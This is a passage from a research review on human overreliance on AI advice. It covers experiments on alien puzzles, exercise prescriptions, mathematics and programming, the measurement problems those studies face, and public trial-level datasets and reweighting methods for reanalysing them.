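Non-overreliers in the first experiment mostly seemed to check that the AI's medicine was valid without looking for a better one. In the second half of the session, they followed 58% of inferior recommendations and 22% of wrong ones. In the second experiment, the rates were similar, at 55% and 18%, for non-overreliers who continued with random assistance. Those who switched to the adapted policy followed 51% of inferior recommendations but 41% of wrong ones.

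The averages for the adapted policy combine people who checked the advice, people who copied it and people who ignored it. Those who ignored it were much slower than the rest. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people need time to learn to check. Participants in the first experiment had ten minutes of random assistance before anything changed, compared with an average of six minutes in the second. Random assistance may teach people to check because they often have to solve the puzzle before they see any advice, which lets them notice when the AI is wrong.

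The advice format may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap between 41% and 18%. The adapted policy always showed non-overreliers wrong advice in the AI-before format, while random assistance sometimes showed it only after they had answered. If AI-after advice is easier to resist, the rates would differ even if nobody had learned a different strategy. But the format could explain nearly the whole gap only if people with random assistance rejected almost all wrong AI-after advice and followed about 36% of wrong AI-before advice.

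In the first experiment, some non-overreliers also received the adapted policy in the second half, with wrong advice in the same AI-before format. They followed about 22% of the wrong advice, compared with 41% in the other experiment. This supports the idea that early exposure matters, but the two experiments used different people and different probes. A direct test would randomly vary how long people receive mixed assistance and then give everyone the same format.

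The increase was large enough to affect scores. A fifth of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so following another 23% of those would lower scores by up to 0.046 points per question. That is close to the 0.04 difference between non-overreliers' scores with the adapted policy and with random assistance.

Non-overreliers who never saw wrong advice also adjusted to what they were shown. They followed 61% of inferior recommendations, worked quickly and rated the AI's help more highly than any other group of non-overreliers. This strategy worked only because the software withheld the AI's wrong answers. If the software had started showing wrong answers, these participants might have followed many of them.

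### Is overreliance a trait?

If overreliance is a trait, the people who overrely most today should also overrely most next month and on other tasks. A label based on a few answers can't establish this. For someone whose true rate of following bad advice is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 14 percentage points with 12 informative trials and about 20 points with six. If the dividing line is 50%, someone who really follows 60% of bad advice would land in the lower half about a quarter of the time with 12 trials and about a third of the time with six.

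The definition of an overrelier is also a problem, because splitting a sample in half always produces overreliers, even if everyone in it is careful. Someone who follows 40% of bad advice could be an overrelier in one sample and not in another. The label may also have depended on which probes people happened to receive in the first experiment, since hard probes are easier to fall for and counted towards a person's rate.

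Tests with large average effects can still be poor at ranking individuals. Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025) explain why in an evaluation of tests of social cognition, such as empathy. When people respond to a task in similar ways, the average effect is clear, but there is little variation to tell them apart. The alien puzzle could therefore work well for comparing time pressure with no time pressure but still be poor at identifying people who overrely.

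#### Skill and effort

People whom the probes had classified as overreliers later scored 0.12 points lower than the others when everyone received AI-before advice on every question. But they may simply have been worse at solving the puzzles. Overreliers did worst with random assistance, which left them without advice on a third of the questions. If people did equally well with both advice formats, the scores imply that overreliers averaged about 0.46 on the questions without advice and non-overreliers about 0.79.

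These estimates are rough, but they change what the label means. For someone who would score 0.46 alone, following an AI that scores 0.70 is a sensible general strategy. Under Fok and Weld's standard, that person overrelies only if they could reasonably have caught the AI's errors. Swaroop and colleagues argue that people rarely reach the AI's wrong answer on their own, so the mistakes they would make unaided should matter little when comparing groups. This argument is more convincing for wrong medicines than for valid but inferior ones.

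Overreliers may also have been less engaged. In both experiments, they reported putting in less effort and feeling that they had less choice about doing the task. But participants answered these questions afterwards, so copying the AI may have made the task feel effortless. Almost all of the pay was a flat $7, and people who copy answers under those terms might behave differently in a job they care about.

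#### Personality

If overreliance reflected a stable personality trait, the same traits should predict it in both experiments. They did not:

| Trait | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Lower in overreliers (p = 0.038) | No clear difference (p = 0.13) |
| Openness | Lower in overreliers (p = 0.020) | No significant difference |
| Agreeableness | No significant difference | Higher in overreliers (p = 0.022) |
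| Neuroticism | No significant difference | Different (p < 0.001), but the paper gives both directions |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Not measured | Lower in overreliers (p < 0.001) |

As in the earlier paper, the printed correlations don't match their p-values, so we can't tell from them how strong these links were. Some of the links are probably chance findings. Even if none of the six traits tested in the first experiment mattered, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opinions other than one's own, looks more promising, but only one of the two experiments measured it.

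Two studies also found little role for need for cognition. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that positive attitudes to AI predicted whether people chose to use it for a task, but need for cognition did not (p = 0.50). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people with greater general trust in automation handed over more decisions to an AI, but need for cognition made no reliable difference. These results concern use of AI rather than overreliance, which is different because people can use AI often and still catch its errors.

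#### Other tasks and other days

Biswas and colleagues also followed 240 people across three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. People's beliefs about its accuracy partly carried over between tasks. For every 10 points more accurate they believed the AI to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within each task, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence justified.

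This carry-over could make overreliance look more stable than it is. Two people with the same personality may behave differently for a whole session because one saw the AI do well early on. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people's reliance was strongly correlated with how much they trusted the AI at the start of each interaction, which suggests that reliance depends on a state that changes as they work. However, the same correlation could appear if some people trusted the AI more throughout.

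A study of advice from people gives more direct evidence that the tendency carries over between tasks. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, asked 177 participants to judge the age and the trustworthiness of the same faces. The advice was the average judgment of earlier participants, though the 177 were not told its source. They gave it an average weight of 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness, so its influence depended on the task. But the paper's means, standard deviations and test statistic together imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the two weights, which means that participants who took more advice on one task tended to take more on the other, at least within a single session.

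Studies over longer periods have had different results. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested 39 people twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants predicted the result of a lottery using its true odds and a video of a human adviser, who was sometimes trying to mislead them. The intraclass correlation for how often they followed the advice was below 0.5, which the researchers rate as poor. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone scored the same both times. Individual scores may therefore be unstable even with many more trials than the alien experiments had, although 39 people are too few for a precise estimate.

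By contrast, *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019) reports considerable stability over nine months. Participants estimated the number of animals in a picture, saw another person's estimate and then revised their own. The average size of their revisions also predicted how they behaved in other social-learning tasks.

The difference may arise because the animal task measures a general willingness to move towards someone else's estimate, while the lottery also requires people to keep track of an adviser whose intentions change. Overreliance depends on both that willingness and the ability to notice bad advice.

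## How do experiments separate learning from reliance?

People may get better at noticing bad advice as they work with an AI. Suppose a participant follows eight of ten wrong recommendations in the first half of a session and four of ten in the second. The participant may have got better at the task, which makes errors easier to see. They may have learned that the AI often fails and started to distrust it. Or they may have got used to the experiment, so they find information on the screen faster and have more time to check the advice.

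Researchers use the word "learning" for gaining skill at the task, finding out how reliable an AI is, and getting used to the experiment. People who gain skill at the task can still do it when the AI is unavailable. Knowing how reliable one AI is helps only with that AI or a similar one, and practice at an experiment helps little outside it.

### Why accuracy with AI can't show skill

Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly on their own, and an AI answers 75% correctly. Someone who copies every recommendation scores 75% without learning anything. Someone who ignores the AI but learns enough to answer 75% correctly gets the same score. Researchers can distinguish the two by taking the AI away, because the copier then scores 60% while the learner still scores 75%.

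When the copier's score drops from 75% to 60%, it returns to where it started, so the copier hasn't lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this problem in coursework, where students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

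What people know about the AI can't affect their scores on an unaided test, because there is no advice to accept or reject, but practice still can, since anyone who has answered 20 questions knows the format. Researchers therefore have another group answer the same questions without AI. Both groups get used to the experiment, so a difference between their final scores probably has another cause. Assigning each person to only one group also prevents habits from carrying over between conditions, as they did in the alien experiment with timers. Researchers randomise which questions come before and after the practice, because an easier final test would make everyone seem to have learned.

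Feedback makes learning and reliance harder to separate, because someone who sees the correct answer after each assisted question learns about the task and about the AI's reliability at the same time. If researchers withhold the answers, participants can judge the AI only against their own knowledge, as people often must at work.

To measure what people have learned about the AI, researchers need both trials with advice and an unaided test. If people follow wrong advice less often over time, still accept correct advice, and score the same without the AI, they have probably learned when to distrust it. If their unaided scores also rise, it is hard to tell whether they learned about the AI or got better at the task, because greater skill also makes the AI's errors easier to catch.

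### Explanations without recommendations

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from AI advice as a by-product of making decisions. Online participants compared two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants needed each of eight facts three times, in a first test, a practice question and a final test. The questions came in random order.

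Each person practiced questions on some facts with AI help and got no feedback on them. They answered questions on other facts alone, then saw either a verdict ("Correct" or "Not quite") or a verdict with an explanation. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments could measure learning but not overreliance.

Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as normalised change:

- If the score rises: (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)
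- If the score falls: (after − before) ÷ before

The score is the share of the possible improvement a person makes, so going from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5. With few questions, this measure tends to be positive even if nobody learns. Going from two correct answers out of three to three out of three scores 1, while the reverse scores only −0.33. Each person had two or three facts per condition, so someone with a steady 70% chance of answering correctly would average about 0.1 without learning anything. The scores therefore need to be compared with those for facts practised without AI.

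| AI help in the practice question | Learning with AI | Learning with verdict only | Learning with verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, but after a first answer (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers to the practice questions, but only an explanation without a recommendation helped them learn more than a verdict did. A researcher who measured only accuracy with AI would have missed this difference.

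Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people given only a fact have to think about it to work out which meal it favours. The three designs were tested in separate experiments. Most participants in the third were paid workers, while most in the others were volunteers, but a replication of the third with volunteers reached the same conclusions. The layout may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others.

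### The exercise-prescription study

An experiment can test whether help that teaches people also protects them from an AI's errors only if the AI is sometimes wrong. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) planted errors to measure both effects. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. One was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates suits him better than running or rope skipping because it improves flexibility.

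Each question tested one of four concepts: the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, their medical condition or their safety. Each participant answered 11 questions on each of three concepts, 33 in total:

| Stage | Questions per concept | Total | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 | 3 | None |
| First practice block | 4 | 12 | One kind for each concept |
| Middle test | 1 | 3 | None |
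| Second practice block | 4 | 12 | One kind for each concept, chosen again |
| Final test | 1 | 3 | None |

Participants received a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation and explanation on request, or no help. A participant might see explanations for every safety question in a block and recommendations for every intensity question. Each concept kept the same kind of help throughout a block, so the researchers could compare the effects of each kind on the next test. The middle test measured what people had learned in the first block and provided a baseline for the second.

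The simulated AI was wrong on three of the 12 questions in each block, one per concept. On those questions, its explanation was true but unhelpful. For Daniel, it might recommend running because running maximises the intensity he is capable of. A participant could catch the error by noticing that running does little for flexibility.

#### Training software to choose the help

Buçinca and colleagues collected data from 142 people in this way and used them to train software that chose the help for each question. The software used Q-learning, a method that estimates from past records which action leads to the best result in each situation. It distinguished 64 situations by the concept, whether the AI was right, the person's earlier answers, and whether their need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) was high or low. It tried to maximise this reward:

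Reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct on the later test

Each "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software learned a policy optimized only for the current answer when λ = 0 (the accuracy policy) and only for the later test when λ = 1 (the learning policy).

The data were much better suited to the accuracy policy. The 142 participants gave 3,408 answers in the practice blocks but only 852 in the tests that followed. The software credited each test answer to all four practice questions on that concept, so it couldn't identify which of them had taught the person anything.

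A single test question is also a poor measure of whether someone understands a concept. With two options, a person who has learned nothing has a 50% chance of being right. If one kind of help taught the concept to an extra 10% of people, all of whom would otherwise have guessed, the share of correct answers would rise by only 5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% with 80% power takes nearly 1,500 test answers for each kind of help. The study had about 213 for each, before the software divided them among 64 situations.

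### Two evaluations of the policies

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants, who again answered 33 questions each. In the first evaluation, 316 people answered 21 practice questions, with two test questions per concept before the practice and two after. The AI was wrong on six of the practice questions. In the second, 964 people answered 15 practice questions, with three test questions per concept before and three after. The AI was wrong on four of the practice questions.

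In both evaluations, people who used the accuracy policy answered more practice questions correctly than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. Some groups achieved complementarity, meaning they scored higher than both the AI and people working alone. In the first evaluation, people with high need for cognition scored 59% alone and 75% with the policy, while the AI scored 71%. In the second, people with low need for cognition scored 77% with the policy, compared with the AI's 73%.

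However, as with the adapted advice in the alien puzzles, the software had information on when the AI was wrong and often withheld help on those questions. Someone who accepted every correct recommendation and got 59% of the remaining questions right would have scored 88% in the first evaluation. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether people could recognise bad advice.

The results for learning were much weaker. In the first evaluation, people with low need for cognition did better on the final test with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). People with high need for cognition showed no such difference, and in the second evaluation learning did not differ significantly between the policies in either group.

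The one positive result doesn't show that the learning policy taught people especially well. People in that result did no better with it than those who saw a recommendation and explanation on every question (p = 0.80). The accuracy policy may have taught them less because it withheld information. Neither evaluation included a group that worked entirely without AI, so we can't tell whether any policy taught people more than practice alone.

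Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second evaluation gave people too little practice, because they had replaced some practice questions with test questions. That is possible, but the first evaluation's finding may also have been due to chance, since the comparison involved only about 100 people. The second evaluation had more people and a more reliable test, so it would normally be more likely to detect a real effect.

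### Learning more and overrelying more

In the second evaluation, among people with low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they also overrelied more. This result casts doubt on what researchers had often assumed, that careful thought both increases learning and reduces overreliance.

In this study, overreliance was the share of wrong answers on questions where the AI was wrong and the person had received some form of help. For people who saw only explanations, this meant choosing the option an unhelpful explanation favoured. Those explanations were true, so a person could learn a fact about running and still be misled into recommending running to Daniel.

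The evidence for the difference in learning is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Buçinca and colleagues report p = 0.04 for both differences, but their test statistic for learning (F = 3.22) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided comparison of two groups.

They also found almost no correlation between learning and overreliance in the first evaluation (r = 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.12). But noise in such short tests pulls correlations towards zero. If both scores had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about −0.09, which is within the interval.

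A later experiment measured both learning and reliance more directly. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose one of seven exercises for a fictional person. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone. The AI was wrong on four of the 14.

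Some participants saw ordinary explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw contrastive explanations, which compared that choice with an alternative. In one of the contrastive groups, the alternative was an answer that software predicted an untrained person would give.

| Help during practice | Correct on the final test | Followed the AI's wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
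| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

Buçinca and colleagues adjusted the test scores for performance on the first five questions. People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's answer with a likely human answer learned more than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), but they followed wrong suggestions just as often. Having people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion didn't reduce overreliance either. The researchers suggest that an explanation of why someone's own answer is worse than the AI's may be especially persuasive.

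The 58% again includes mistakes that people would have made alone, since the researchers built the AI's errors from the wrong answers people were most likely to give. On these questions, people were right 29% of the time without AI and 14% of the time with it, so the bad advice lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

The comparison with the group that had no help is also not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with AI. This could have made those groups look more skilled, although adjusting for first-test scores should reduce the problem. The exclusions don't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation, because the same rule applied to all of them.

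### Taking AI away after practice

In the exercise experiment, people who practised with AI did better alone afterwards than people who had practised without it, but several other experiments found the opposite. The people without AI in the exercise experiment had no explanations to learn from, whereas working through a maths problem can itself teach someone how to solve the next one.

#### High-school mathematics

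The largest classroom experiment on this question took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a standard version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

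| Version | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

The practice scores were misleading in both cases. Students with the standard version seemed to be doing better than the others but had learned less, and the large gain from hints disappeared when students worked alone. Asking students how much they had learned would not have helped, since those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

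The test measured learning rather than overreliance, but students did overrely on the AI during practice. PsyPost reports that the standard version was right only 51% of the time and that students copied its wrong answers. That version used GPT-4, which is far weaker at mathematics than current systems, so its errors might have caused some of the harm.

#### Fractions with a correct AI

More recent experiments found harm even when the AI had the correct answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to each fraction problem. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more questions. This design measures unaided performance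 and persistence rather than overreliance.

| Experiment | Correct after AI was removed | Correct in the group without AI | Skipped after AI was removed | Skipped in the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a first test (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the difference because its exclusion rules left more weak solvers in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check, but people with AI could meet the practice requirement by copying. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it.

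In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test before the practice, and the groups lost similar shares of people. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final test, so that both groups saw the same change on screen. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019).

Part of the remaining gap may come from giving up rather than from lower skill, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. On the problems they attempted in the second experiment, people were right about 79% of the time after using AI and 83% without it. This comparison is imperfect because people probably skip the problems they find hardest. The difference in skipping could also be due to chance (p = 0.24). Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they had no financial reason to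 persist.

The lower scores don't necessarily mean that AI reduced people's skill, because the others had solved 11 practice problems themselves and may have improved. To distinguish lost skill from missed practice, researchers have to compare people's scores with their own earlier ones. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the first, while the group without AI scored 1 point higher. That looks more like lost skill than missed practice. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The final test also came immediately after researchers removed the AI, so the effect may not last.

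#### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. The programmers first did a short unaided exercise, which let them get used to the platform and let the researchers measure their existing skill. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

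The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give 17% and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

These experiments need a control group that works without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Secret AI use makes the groups more alike and can hide a real difference between them. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. They also spread the quiz over several pages because participants were finding answers to some questions in the wording of others.

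The recordings suggest the effect depends on how people use AI. Four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the gap may reflect existing differences between the people.

Other experiments support the idea that the kind of help matters. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, found learning gains of 17% among those given worked maths solutions that ChatGPT had written in advance, compared with 1.85% among those given no help.

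Shen and Tamkin measured skill rather than overreliance, but their results suggest how weak skills could lead to overreliance. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging, the skill people need to find errors in an AI's code. To test the connection, researchers could give both groups an AI after the quiz, plant errors in its code, and see which group accepts more of them.

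## Which datasets are available, and what can they be reused for?

Researchers with a record of every trial could settle several doubts about these experiments without recruiting new participants, as Guo and colleagues did in their reanalyses. How much they can do with a dataset depends on what the original researchers recorded for each decision.

### What one row should contain

A useful dataset has one row for each trial. The invented row below describes an alien puzzle in the AI-after format.

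| Field | Example | What researchers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Person 27 | Tell 100 decisions by one person from one decision each by 100 people |
| Item | Puzzle 14 (hard) | Separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the question |
| Order | Ninth question | Study learning, tiredness or reactions to an earlier error |
| Ground truth | Tranquilizers | Tell overreliance from appropriate reliance |
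| Advice | Vitamins | Calculate any measure of reliance |
| Explanation | "Broken bones" | Test whether flawed reasoning helped people catch the error |
| First answer | Tranquilizers | Calculate RAIR, RSR or the weight of advice |
| Final answer | Vitamins | Calculate reliance or final accuracy |
| Confidence | 60% before, 75% after | Tell people who gave up a guess from people who gave up something they knew |
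| Response time | 52 seconds, then 14 | Tell quick copying from slow checking |
| Condition | AI-after | Compare kinds of assistance |
| Probability of that condition | 1 in 3 | Reweight the trials to evaluate a new policy |

Some analyses need several of these fields at once. Kokje and colleagues found that people who rejected wrong advice about faces were more confident than people who made errors, but people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were not. This comparison required the first answer, the final answer, the confidence rating and whether the advice was correct for each trial.

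Item numbers are also of limited use if the dataset doesn't include the items. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) compares models that predict people's final decisions from the features of each case and the AI's recommendation. The paper's own method first estimates how people decide alone, using a separate group that worked without AI, so it needs a dataset that includes unaided decisions.

The order of trials matters because people react to what they have already seen. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answer was right. A model given only the AI's stated confidence predicted the size of each bet with an average error of 2.9 cents. Adding the person's earlier bets and results reduced the error to 2.0 cents.

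### The main public datasets

Five public datasets cover most of the designs described so far.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the AI's errors | First answer | Feedback on each trial | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAIID | Classify paintings, city photographs, sarcastic posts, incomes and skin lesions | Earlier participants' errors, plus random shifts; a real model for skin lesions | Yes | No | MIT |
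| Chess | Choose the best move | A chess engine's seventh-best move | Yes | Yes | CC BY-NC-ND for the article describing the data |
| Loans | Approve or reject an application | A simple model's errors, selected by the researchers | Yes | None reported | CC BY 4.0 |
| ChatGPT advice | Answer academic multiple-choice questions | A language model's own errors | Yes | Yes | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Betting | Judge whether an AI's answer is right | A random script | No | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

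The MIT, Apache and CC BY licences allow commercial use. Creative Commons licences marked "NC" do not, and those marked "ND" forbid sharing adapted versions. If the chess article's licence also covers its data files, nobody may publish a cleaned or merged copy of them.

#### HAIID

HAIID has the most participants of the five datasets. The AIMS entry for *HAIID* in a Stanford registry lists 1,126 people and 152 items across the five tasks. The data come from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), in which people answered on a sliding scale before and after they saw advice.

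For the four tasks that anyone could do, the "AI" advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Some people saw it labelled as AI advice and others as human advice, so researchers studying reliance on AI have to separate the two groups. The advice also tends to be wrong on items that fool people, so researchers need the answers participants gave before seeing it to exclude those who had already made the same mistake.

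HAIID's most useful feature for reuse is that its advice was randomly changed. Vodrahalli and colleagues moved the advice towards the correct answer by a fifth of the scale on 25% of trials, moved it away by the same amount on another 25%, and left the rest unchanged. The shift could turn correct advice into wrong advice when the original was close to the middle of the scale. Researchers can therefore compare people who saw right and wrong advice about the same painting, so the painting's difficulty can't explain differences between the two groups.

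#### Chess moves

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles with advice from an AI. The AI suggested either the best move found by Stockfish, a chess program, or the seventh-best, which always put the player at a disadvantage. For half of the people, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last ten. The other half had the reverse order.

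This design gives each person about 12 or 18 wrong suggestions, depending on the order, which is far more than in most experiments. Participants also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI after every puzzle, so the data suit studies of how people adjust when an AI suddenly gets better or worse. The data are less suited to estimating how often people follow a good system's rare mistakes, because half of all suggestions were wrong. The files contain no response times or explanations.

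Combining the files in the dataset *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) requires care. Each person has one file, and the participant and condition numbers appear only in the file name. Each file also mixes the 30 main trials with practice puzzles and total scores.

#### Loan decisions

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), two samples of 281 and 248 people decided whether to approve loans. The researchers picked ten cases for the trials. Their model was right about only six of them (60%), but they told some participants that it was 75% accurate.

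The selection of cases can limit later analyses of these data. In a pilot without AI, people got only 20% of the difficult cases right, below the 50% they would get by guessing. If the four cases that the AI got wrong were equally difficult, about two in five participants would have made the AI's mistake on all four before seeing its advice (0.8⁴ = 0.41). RSR would be undefined for them because they would have had no correct initial answers to keep.

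The later release, *User Interaction Dataset for CSCW 2023 paper* (2025), also includes the code for the experiment's interface, so others can rerun the study with different advice. Its licence allows this as long as users credit the creators.

#### ChatGPT advice

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) collected 2,828 answers from 118 Berkeley students in April 2023. The advice, including its errors, came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that period. Students stated how likely each of the four options was before and after the advice, which gives more detail than a single choice. Zhang also randomly varied whether the advice came with a justification and whether its source was described as an "AI chatbot" or an "expert".

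The answers are spread over as many as 688 questions, and about four answers per question are too few to estimate a question's difficulty well from these data alone. Students could stop after 20 questions, so the later trials come only from those who chose to continue.

According to the paper, its online repository leaves out the survey responses, but in repository notes updated on 20 May 2023, Zhang describes it as containing all the collected data. A public listing, *ChatGPT Advice Responses* (2023), also describes the participants' answers as part of the dataset.

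#### Bets on an AI's answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues recorded about 18,000 bets, 60 from each participant. They invented the questions so that participants couldn't look up the answers and had to rely on the AI's stated confidence. The data can therefore be used to study how people use a confidence score, but not whether they can catch a mistake by checking the AI's answer.

Because the paper gives the exact rules that generated the AI's answers, others can calculate how well an ideal participant would do. In the normal version, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence would judge about 91% of them correctly. The group that saw only this version got 89% right, so they used the confidence scores almost as well as possible. Dhuliawala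 and colleagues have released a slightly edited copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

#### Other data, and two gaps

Some smaller datasets suit particular questions. *Calibrating Trust Towards An Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram) provides 159 trials for each of 74 people, enough to study individual differences in detail. *Script and Data* (Suffel, 2025) covers several rounds of a simplified air traffic control task.

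The trial data from the alien puzzles and the exercise-prescription study do not seem to be public. They would be valuable because both studies randomly varied the kind of assistance within each person's session, which none of the five main datasets does. Researchers who want to reanalyse the data would probably have to ask Swaroop and colleagues or Buçinca and colleagues.

### Estimating a policy that nobody received

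Random variation lets researchers estimate how well people would perform under a policy that the experiment never tested. For example, a policy might give AI-before advice on easy puzzles and AI-after advice on hard ones. In the mixed condition of the alien experiments, each puzzle came with no AI, AI-before advice or AI-after advice at random, so about a third of the trials match this policy by chance.

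The invented results below come from 600 such trials, with 100 in each cell.

| | No AI | AI-before | AI-after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 70 correct | 85 correct | 80 correct |
| Hard puzzles | 40 correct | 50 correct | 60 correct |

The 200 matching trials contain 145 correct answers (85 + 60). Each kind of assistance had a one in three chance of appearing, so each matching trial counts as three trials. That gives 435 correct answers out of 600, or 72.5%, compared with 70% if every puzzle came with AI-after advice.

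Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting:

- Estimated score = sum of (result ÷ probability of the assistance shown) over the matching trials ÷ number of all trials

Here the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple average of the matching trials gives the same 72.5% when the probabilities are equal, but it can be wrong when they are unequal. Suppose the researchers had shown no AI on 10% of trials and each kind of advice on 45%, and wanted to evaluate using no AI on easy puzzles and AI-after advice on hard ones. They would have about 30 matching easy trials with 21 correct answers, and 135 matching hard trials with 81. The simple average is 62% because most of the matching trials use hard puzzles. Dividing each result by the probability of its condition gives (21 ÷ 0.1 + 81 ÷ 0.45) ÷ 600 = 65%, which is correct when half the puzzles are easy.

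The exercise-prescription study shows why a dataset should include the exact probability of assigning each kind of assistance. Buçinca and colleagues describe the choice as uniform in their introduction, but report in their methods section that they deliberately used the no-AI option less often than the others. Learning their policies with Q-learning didn't require these probabilities, but reweighting the trials would.

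Reweighting also discards most of the data. With 200 matching trials, the 95% confidence interval around 72.5% runs from about 67% to 78%, even before accounting for the same people having made many of the decisions. The new policy's 2.5-point advantage could easily be due to chance. Researchers would still need to test the policy on new people, especially if they had picked it as the best of many.

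### When reweighting fails

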